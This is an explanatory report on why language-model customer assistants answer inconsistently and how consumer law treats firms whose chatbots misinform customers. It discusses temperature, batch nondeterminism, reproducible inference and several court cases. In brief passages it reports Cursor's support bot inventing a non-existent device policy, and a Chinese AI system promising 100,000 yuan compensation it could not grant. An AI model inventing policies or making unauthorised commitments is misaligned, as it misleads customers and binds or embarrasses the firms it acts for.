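# Making language models predictable enough for legal duties to consumers

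## What varies in a language model's answers and what the law asks of firms

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Banks, insurers, airlines and shops use these models to answer customers' questions and sometimes to carry out requests, such as issuing a refund. Because the choice of each piece usually involves chance, two customers who ask the same question may get different answers, and so may one customer who asks it twice.

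Firms that use language models have legal duties to describe products accurately, treat customers fairly and explain refusals. When older software caused a firm to breach these duties, someone could identify the output it should have produced. *Probability is not a bug*, an article by the UK law firm Freeths for financial technology companies, explains why this is harder with language models. An error in conventional code is a departure from a defined, testable result, whereas uncertainty is part of how a language model works. A firm would therefore struggle to sue its supplier merely because the system it ordered is probabilistic. How much variation the firm can tolerate depends on what "predictable" means and which duty is at stake.

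### How a model chooses each token

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and at every step it gives each one a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and gives the others more of a chance.

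*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary, contains an example of this calculation for a toy support assistant with only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the four scores sum to 19.125. The exponential of 2.5 is 12.182, so looking up the order has a probability of 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637.

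| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

If the software chooses by sampling, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 means the assistant looks up the order, and one from there to 0.839 means it escalates. Higher ranges lead to other actions, and in the highest the assistant denies the request. About 19 in every 1,000 customers would be denied at temperature 1, and about 79 at temperature 2. Some systems discard the least probable tokens before the draw, which would prevent these denials.

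Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Software uses it when the temperature is set to zero, because the sampling formula would otherwise divide by zero. Answers can still vary, because the load on a shared server changes how the server groups requests and therefore how it rounds its arithmetic, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

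The model adds each chosen token to the text and computes new scores from the longer text, so small chances of choosing a different token add up over an answer. If the most probable token had a 99% chance of being chosen at every step, the model would choose it every time in a 60-token answer only about 55% of the time. Many of the departures would be harmless changes of wording, but some would turn "you will pay" into "you may pay", and the model would generate the rest of the answer from the changed sentence.

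Firms do not always control the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove the setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. A bank that wants greedy decoding has to choose a model that still supports it.

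Answers can vary even when the random numbers used in the draw are fixed. Hydari and Iqbal note that the system may retrieve a different document before the model starts writing, a database record may have changed, or a tool may time out and trigger a fallback.

### An invented savings account

The following example is invented. A customer holds £8,000 in a one-year fixed-term account that pays 4%. Early withdrawal costs 90 days' interest, which comes to

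$$£8{,}000 \times 0.04 \times \frac{90}{365} = £78.90$$

The bank waives the charge if the customer has been diagnosed with a terminal illness. The customer asks the language model assistant on the bank's website what it would cost to take the money out now.

Conventional software could calculate the charge in one line. The bank uses a language model because customers ask in their own words and may mention an important fact only in passing. Someone who writes that they have had bad news from the hospital and need their savings may owe nothing, and a careful member of staff would ask about it. A model could wrongly quote £80 by treating 90 days as a quarter of a year, or £320 by confusing the charge with the whole year's interest. It could also quote £78.90 without mentioning the waiver, which would be right for most customers but badly wrong for a few.

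### Five meanings of "predictable"

People who ask for a predictable assistant may have any of five properties in mind. (Researchers sometimes use the word for yet another, whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.)

The strictest form of predictability is exact reproducibility, meaning that the same input gives the same output, character for character. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured this in *LLM Output Drift*, a study of financial tasks at IBM, by counting the edits needed to turn one output into another and accepting only a count of zero. Exact reproducibility would help an auditor who wants to replay a conversation. It helps customers less, because they seldom type the same message and even one added comma makes a new input.

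Consistency of meaning is a looser standard than exact reproducibility, because answers to the same question, or to rewordings of it, need only agree in substance. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the two separately by scoring both the raw text and the answer extracted from it. In the data-processing tasks of *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), outputs differed as strings 1% to 7% of the time, but a second language model, used as a judge, rated their meaning the same in more than 99% of cases. Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it, and a customer who asks to "end my plan" should fare no worse than one who asks to "cancel my subscription". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models on paraphrased instructions and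 found that sensitivity to superficial changes differed widely between them.

Comparing the substance of answers also requires deciding what counts as the same. Khatchadourian and Franco treat two figures as equal if they are within 5% of each other, a tolerance they take from accounting practice, so £80 and £78.90 count as the same answer. That may be reasonable for a company's annual accounts, but a customer quoting a charge back to the bank needs the exact sum.

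A system's output is bounded if it cannot produce anything outside a set fixed in advance. One way to bound it is to restrict the vocabulary at each step to tokens that keep the text valid under a formal grammar, a method that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists alongside greedy decoding and sampling. If the bank limited its assistant to four approved replies, none of which contained the figure £320, the assistant could never quote that figure, but it could still send the wrong reply.

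The failure rate that should be low and known is the share of real conversations in which the system breaks a stated requirement. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) frames this as "What is the violation probability?" and adds that consequences matter as well as frequency. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two in a score, calculated as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. In their simulated airline service desk, the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake the savings assistant is liable to make. Unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks were less common. A language model judged the conversations in their study, so the rates also reflect that model's errors. Knowing the failure rate is harder than keeping it low, because a rate measured on simulated customers is only an estimate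 of the rate among real ones.

The remaining property is stability when the model or its settings change. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, although customers had changed nothing. Suppliers now sell dated versions that should stay the same, but only for a limited time. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025 on 1 April 2027, less than seventeen months later. A bank that tests its assistant in January may therefore be running a different model by the following winter. The new version may also treat old instructions differently. Anthropic warns developers that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but no longer does so on version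 5.2 at medium effort and above. It advises them to run their own tests again.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the savings assistant tells every customer, in identical words, that withdrawal costs £78.90. Its answers are exactly reproducible, but they misinform every terminally ill customer who asks, because the charge is waived for them. An assistant that words each reply differently but always gets the charge and the waiver right gives every customer correct information, even though its answers are not exactly reproducible.

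In one common measure, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An assistant that always fails has *p* = 0 and scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to measure consistency separately from accuracy, but a manager who reads it as a measure of quality will prefer the assistant that always fails.

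Steady mistakes of this kind occur in real models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers agreed with it in meaning. Across nine open models of up to 72 billion parameters, the mistakes that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A popular method of detecting errors, which looks for disagreement among samples, did little better than guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse. Those models are now old, and the questions were trivia and school science, so the proportions may differ for a current model answering questions about accounts. But a bank still cannot detect a mistake by repeating a question if its assistant makes the same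 mistake every time. Asking a different model helps more. A larger model from another family repeated only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors.

### Five kinds of legal duty

Consumer rules differ in what they require of a firm's statements and decisions, and each kind of duty seems to need a different kind of predictability.

Some rules require a firm to include a warning or disclaimer in set terms, and even a faithful paraphrase does not comply. One of Khatchadourian and Franco's tasks used such a rule, requiring a message to a client to carry a disclaimer that matched a template exactly. This seems to demand exact reproducibility, but only of one passage. Bounded output might be enough, as might ordinary software that pastes the text beneath whatever the model has written. Can a firm separate the prescribed text so that variation elsewhere no longer matters?

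A second group of rules forbids misleading statements. Firms can choose their own wording, but the substance must not mislead, including through what they leave out, as when the assistant quotes £78.90 without mentioning the waiver. A low failure rate seems more relevant here than consistency of meaning, since consistently misleading answers are no better than occasional ones. But even if the assistant answers 9,999 customers correctly, that may not help the bank against the one it misinformed. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal considered a single wrong answer from an airline's chatbot.

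Duties to deliver good outcomes concern the customer base as a whole. The leading example is the Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of how financial firms treat customers, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Freeths stress that the obligation is continuous and that a supplier's disclaimers do not transfer it to anyone else. A named senior manager must also be able to show that they took reasonable steps to govern the system, or face personal consequences. A low, known failure rate suits such a duty well, and so does stability, since the firm must keep delivering good outcomes after the supplier changes the model. But a low average can hide failures concentrated in one group. If one customer in 500 is terminally ill and the savings assistant fails all of them but nobody else, its overall failure rate is 0.2%. That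 could be judged a good result overall or a complete failure for the group with the most to lose.

Other rules give people a right to reasons, especially when a lender turns them down. Freeths notes that firms must be able to explain such decisions to consumers, regulators and courts, and that the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, has questioned the mathematical reliability of common tools for explaining a model's output. Stable decisions are not enough to meet this duty, because a model can reach the same decision by different steps each time. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two models three times on each of 100 synthetic cases from financial compliance and data checking. The share of runs that matched the most common decision was 95.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. For the full sequence of look-ups behind each decision,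 including their inputs, the share was only 51.5% and 45.0%, and with three runs it cannot fall below 33%.

Part of that gap is trivial, since a reworded note counts as a different input, but part of it is substantive. In one case Sonnet escalated a data problem in all three runs, but its search had found a record of 50 similar cases in two of them and nothing in the third. If the decision had been to refuse a loan, the firm would need to determine which reasons the applicant should receive. US and EU lending laws impose that requirement in different ways.

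Finally, firms must keep records so that a supervisor or a court can later establish what happened. Khatchadourian and Franco take this to require exact reproducibility, because an examiner may want a decision reproduced months or years afterwards. In the passages they quote, international and US regulators ask for consistent and traceable decisions, clear accountability and proper documentation, but do not mention identical text. A stored transcript of the savings assistant's reply would show what the customer was told without the reply having to be generated again, just as a recorded telephone call shows what a bank's staff said.

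However, the record must also be complete, and repeating a run does not show whether it is. Khatchadourian deleted either the first look-up or every look-up from the logs of 48 runs. The damaged logs still matched one another perfectly, and all passed a format check. Comparing them with a second log, written as each look-up finished, revealed the missing entries in all 48. This leaves open whether a firm needs a model that can repeat its answers to meet this duty, or a reliable log of what the model did the first time.

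## Moffatt v Air Canada and liability for a single wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerned an answer from the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because a close relative has died. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about these fares. The chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer.

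The chatbot's reply was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page of Air Canada's website with the actual policy, which did not cover requests made after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

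The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had given no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against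 another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the terms that govern its fares, but it never produced the relevant part, so Rivers found the defence unproven.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give a difference of C$670.88. Two slips in the addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but did not say what care would have been enough. The decision mentions no evidence that the airline had tested the chatbot or compared its answers with the policy. The case therefore leaves open whether a more careful airline would have won. As a small-claims decision, it also does not bind other courts.

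### What kind of chatbot it was

The decision does not show that the chatbot was a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and Rivers described it only as an automated system that responds to what a visitor types. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have been a rule-based program that chose pre-written replies by keyword, in which case the mistake could have been an inaccurate or outdated script. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada's chief information officer told the *Globe and Mail* in 2023 that the airline had launched the chatbot as an AI "experiment", but companies also used the term "AI" for software that sorted questions and picked a stored reply.

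If the reply came from a script, the chatbot's output would have been bounded and exactly reproducible, and every customer who asked the same question would have received the same wrong answer. Neither property would have helped Air Canada, which lost because the answer was wrong and the airline had not taken reasonable care. The tribunal's reasoning did not involve randomness.

However, a script is easier to check. An employee who read it alongside the bereavement policy would have noticed the contradiction. A language model has no list of replies to read, so a firm that uses one has to show in other ways that it took care.

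### The policy that Cursor's support bot invented

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In April 2025 a developer noticed that switching between computers logged them out, and wrote to customer support. According to eWeek, the reply came from "Sam" and stated that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Ars Technica reported in *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) that Sam was a bot and that no such policy existed.

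Users who read about the supposed rule on Reddit took it as official, and several said they were cancelling. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative replied there about three hours after the first post, saying that customers could use as many machines as they liked and that the AI support bot had been wrong. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, later apologised.

The invented one-device limit was believable because it would explain a real fault that was logging customers out. It was also harder to anticipate than Air Canada's mistake, because a firm can test whether its assistant describes each existing policy correctly but cannot list every policy a model might make up. One customer posted the reply, so the wrong answer reached many people who had never written to Sam.

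### When reasonable care is a defence

A customer who sues for negligence must show that the firm was careless, not only that its answer was wrong. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on how English courts would apply this to chatbots. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, which is an expert opinion about existing law, and the courts may disagree with it.

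According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks a court should focus on careless acts that allowed the false output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than on the output itself. The courts would probably consider which model the business chose, how it tested the model and what guidance its industry followed, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

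In the savings example, suppose the assistant quotes a charge of £320 for an early withdrawal instead of £78.90, and the customer takes out an expensive loan to avoid it. If the bank had tested the assistant thoroughly on questions about charges, reviewed its conversations and corrected the faults it found, it could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and it might win even though the answer was wrong. A bank that had put the model on its website untested would struggle to make that argument.

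The bank would be in a weaker position if an employee had given the wrong answer. Employers are generally liable for their employees' careless mistakes at work, even if they trained them well. As Slaughter and May explain, this rule of vicarious liability does not apply to an AI tool, because the tool is not a person. The customer has to show that the firm itself was careless. A negligence claim may therefore be harder to win when a chatbot misinforms a customer than when a careless clerk gives the same answer.

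Customers also rarely know how a firm tested its software. A&O Shearman reports that courts could draw inferences against a firm whose failure to keep records left a gap in the evidence. Rivers did something similar by accepting Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way when Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

In China, a developer defeated a claim under a fault-based standard. In 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he produced evidence of the error, the system promised compensation of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, Sixth Tone reported. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. In January 2026 the court dismissed the claim, holding that the system could not make a binding promise on the developer's behalf. Neither side appealed. The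 law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese courts' approach as strict about illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

That result may not help a bank or an airline much. Liang asked the developer's system about a third party, a university, whereas Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares. It is reasonable to expect more care from a firm when its chatbot describes a policy the firm wrote.

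### When reasonable care is not a defence

Laws against misleading consumers concern what a firm stated and how those statements were likely to affect people's decisions. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, applied such a law to an AI chatbot in May 2026. A consumer association had complained about the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment firm owned by two doctors (DLA Piper, 2026). In response to three differently worded questions about the doctors' qualifications, the chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, specialists in aesthetic medicine, and specialists in aesthetic treatments. They had no specialist qualification, and two of the three titles do not exist in Germany.

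Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. It also said that the chatbot's source material contained only accurate text from its website, and that it could not have foreseen the mistake. The court rejected these arguments because Aesthetify had chosen to communicate with customers through the chatbot and had enough control over it to be responsible for its answers. Since the company had itself broken the law on misleading statements, the court did not need to decide whether it had been careful. The judges added that the company would have lost on that point too, because prospective patients were obviously likely to ask whether the doctors were specialists.

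The ease with which Aesthetify had repaired the chatbot was part of the evidence that it controlled the chatbot's answers. After the association complained, the company added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. The case continued because German law generally presumes that a firm will repeat a breach until it signs an undertaking with a penalty attached, and Aesthetify had not signed one. The court ordered it not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. Because a breach must be culpable to be fined, the company's care could matter at that later stage. The judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The court also left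 open whether a firm would be responsible for a false answer that a user had provoked with a leading question.

The UK has a similar rule in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced older regulations on unfair trading in April 2025. A trader breaks the rule by giving false or misleading information that is likely to lead the average consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The customer does not have to show that the trader was careless or knew the information was false. Since the Act covers any "act or omission" relating to the supply of a product to "a consumer", one wrong answer seems to be enough to break the rule.

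Transactional decisions include keeping a product and exercising a right under a contract, so the Act also applies to answers that a firm gives after the sale. It would not have protected all of Cursor's customers, because a consumer is someone acting wholly or mainly outside their business, and many people use a code editor for work.

Under this rule, the bank's tests would not excuse the £320 quotation. The figure is false and might well lead an average customer to leave the money in the account. A quotation of £80 is also false, but it would probably not be a breach, because an extra £1.10 is unlikely to change the average customer's decision.

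The answer that omits the waiver for terminally ill customers is harder to assess. Under the Act, it is unfair to omit information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and most savers do not need to know about the waiver. But if a group is particularly vulnerable to a practice, for instance because of poor health, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this, the test uses an average member of that group. A bank that wrote a waiver for terminally ill customers could hardly argue that it did not foresee that they would need to know about it. An answer of £78.90 could therefore be misleading for terminally ill customers even if it is lawful for most others.

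Care still matters in some parts of the Act. One prohibition applies only when a trader falls short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect. Misleading actions and omissions are also criminal offences, but a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that the cause was a mistake, an accident or something else beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The bank's testing records would be valuable evidence for this defence. The defence applies only to the offences, so regulators can still enforce the underlying prohibition without a prosecution.

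One of those regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), firms are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it indicates how the CMA is likely to respond to a firm that blames its chatbot or its supplier.

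The CMA tells firms to test agents before using them and to have experienced staff regularly review conversations and complaints. When firms find a problem, they should correct prompts or workflows quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. The CMA also calls for a "human in the loop", but its examples describe staff reviewing conversations rather than approving each reply before the customer sees it. Some wrong answers will therefore reach customers even if a firm follows the advice. The guidance does not exempt the firm from responsibility for them, though a good record of testing and quick correction might make the CMA less inclined to impose a heavy penalty.

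Customers who want their money back have gained less from the new law so far. The Act provides for rights of redress, but the main provisions were not yet in force in April 2026. Until they are, consumers can still use their rights under the older regulations, as MyLawyer's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* explains.

### What disclaimers can and cannot do

Many firms post a notice near their chatbot that its answers may be wrong, which can help them defend a negligence claim. According to A&O Shearman's account of the taskforce's view, a court may be less likely to treat text as the provider's own statement if the provider clearly presents it as AI-generated and states that nobody has reviewed it. The provider may still imply something about how it developed or tested the tool.

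A bank or airline has less to gain from such a notice than the developer of a general-purpose assistant. Slaughter and May report that the court would probably treat a chatbot's answers as the business's statements if the business presents the chatbot on its own website as a source of information about its products. McMillan recommends disclaimers but warns that they may not fully protect a company. *Moffatt* does not show whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, since Rivers mentions no warning about the chatbot's accuracy. The nearest equivalent was the link to the correct page, which did not help the airline.

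In the Hamm case, Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges found no evidence that people generally do this, and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They also doubted that the company would have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers. That reasoning seems to apply equally to a standard warning at the bottom of a chat window.

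A prominent, specific warning could have more effect under the UK Act, because the average consumer is "reasonably circumspect" and might then check a figure before acting on it, but a false figure would still be false. When deciding whether a trader has omitted something, a court must consider any limits of space or time and any steps the trader took to provide the information elsewhere. These factors are unlikely to excuse leaving the waiver out of the savings assistant's answer, since a chat window has room for a sentence about it. Information in a place where the consumer is unlikely to see it also counts as omitted.

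Labelling a chatbot as AI does not make its answers accurate. The CMA tells firms to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if this might affect the customers' decisions. With a label, Cursor's customers would have known that Sam was not a person, and some might then have questioned the reply, but the one-device rule would still have been false.

General warnings also appear beside correct and incorrect answers alike, so they do not show customers which ones to check. The bank could instead tell customers that the assistant does not quote withdrawal charges and direct them to a calculator or a member of staff. An assistant that followed this restriction would never state a wrong charge, but the notice alone cannot make the model follow it.

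## The same prompt sent many times at temperature zero

A bank that wants its assistant to answer every customer alike might begin by setting the temperature to zero, but the answers can still vary. In September 2025 Thinking Machines, an AI research company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

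All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 answers must have split many more times later, because no complete answer appeared more than 78 times. Thinking Machines compared only the wording, so the experiment does not show how many of the 80 distinct answers differed on facts.

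### Why the answers differ

Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in language models. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. The exact sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is 1.0043. If a computer adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, the total is just over halfway between 1 and 1.0078, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

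A language model does a vast number of such additions for every token. It usually runs on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. Small programs called kernels divide the work among the cores. When the batch is large, a kernel can give each core a whole sum. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and then combine their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, so the total may round differently.

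A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between them. Yuan and colleagues gave a slightly different explanation, that the scheduling of parallel tasks determines the order of addition. Thinking Machines quoted this explanation and objected that a GPU gets exactly the same result when it multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times. A server that received the same batch of requests again would also give the same answers. Engineers can make exact reproducibility possible by writing kernels that keep to one order of addition.

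Rounding differences are usually too small to affect the text, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the two runs chose different words and generated the rest of their answers from different text.

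Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often this changes the substance of an answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding. Between the three levels, the wording of Qwen3-30B's solution changed on 790 problems and its final answer changed on 33, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16, or 1.2%. Yet each model's accuracy varied by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, because the mistakes that appeared at one level roughly balanced those that disappeared. If the savings assistant behaved similarly, a few customers would get a different figure at busy times, and a bank that monitored only average accuracy would not notice.

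These results also show that a model's measured consistency depends heavily on the test used. By an exact-match test, Qwen3-30B would be inconsistent on 60% of the problems, although most of the changes were only in wording. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites an argument by Yao and colleagues that researchers should compare meaning instead, and reports results that support it. For a bank, the 2.5% matters more than the 60%, unless the bank has to reproduce the exact text.

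### Making the arithmetic independent of the load

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. To split a sum of 1,000 items, for example, it might always use three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel would vary the number of pieces with the load. When Thinking Machines repeated its Feynman experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

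Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. In another test by Thinking Machines, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones, or 42 after the company improved one of them. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server, that was about 34% slower than normal. The improved Thinking Machines version was 62% slower.

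Other researchers measured larger slowdowns. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. When a new request needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell to about 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports that output can fall by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues found that the reproducible modes of SGLang and vLLM, another open-source program, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as normal, although some of the slowest results came from servers that could not keep up with their queues.

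Xin and colleagues' own method takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that load affects the answer mainly by changing which kernel the server selects. Their software finds the few settings that control this choice and fixes them in advance. But the best settings depend on the traffic. In one test, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents. A bank whose customers all write at once after a change in interest rates might therefore get reproducible but slow answers.

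A firm that runs an open model on its own servers can already switch these modes on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that is off by default. It also works above temperature zero, where a "seed" fixes the random numbers. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an equivalent mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which vLLM has validated it.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both programs' reproducible modes, each with two versions of an important kernel. The tests varied the batch, the way the server divided a long prompt, and whether it reused calculations from earlier requests, then compared the model's scores for the next token bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, and one vLLM combination matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Gemma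 3 is not on vLLM's list, so this does not contradict vLLM's documentation, and a small difference in scores may not change the text. But a firm would need to test its own model and kernels before telling an auditor that it could reproduce an answer.

Changing the hardware can also change the answer. Batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A bank that replaces its servers may be unable to reproduce answers from the old ones.

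Firms that use a model hosted by its supplier have less control, because they cannot choose the kernels. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, describes answers as "(mostly) deterministic" if the developer keeps the seed and every other setting the same. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint" to help developers notice changes to its systems. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can still vary when the seed and fingerprint both match. In a developer forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed for removal in one interface and does not offer it in the newer one. Cohere, by contrast, tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that this may no longer hold after a model update.

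A request for temperature zero may have no effect. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, which states that setting a temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". A developer who receives a normal reply from such a model could wrongly record that the model used greedy decoding.

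### Reasoning models and changes of hardware

The longer a model's output, the more near ties are likely to occur. This is a particular problem for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

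Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens. The abstract reports variation of "up to 9%" and a difference of 9,000 tokens, which understates the spread because a standard deviation measures a typical distance from the average, and the most different set-ups were further apart. The corresponding figures for the two ordinary models were less than 2 points for accuracy, and 119 and 211 tokens for length, though Yuan and colleagues had limited these models to much shorter answers.

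The accuracy result partly reflects the small number of problems, since each of the 30 is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, even though its text diverged on more than 90% of them. As in Xin and colleagues' test, far more answers changed in wording than in substance.

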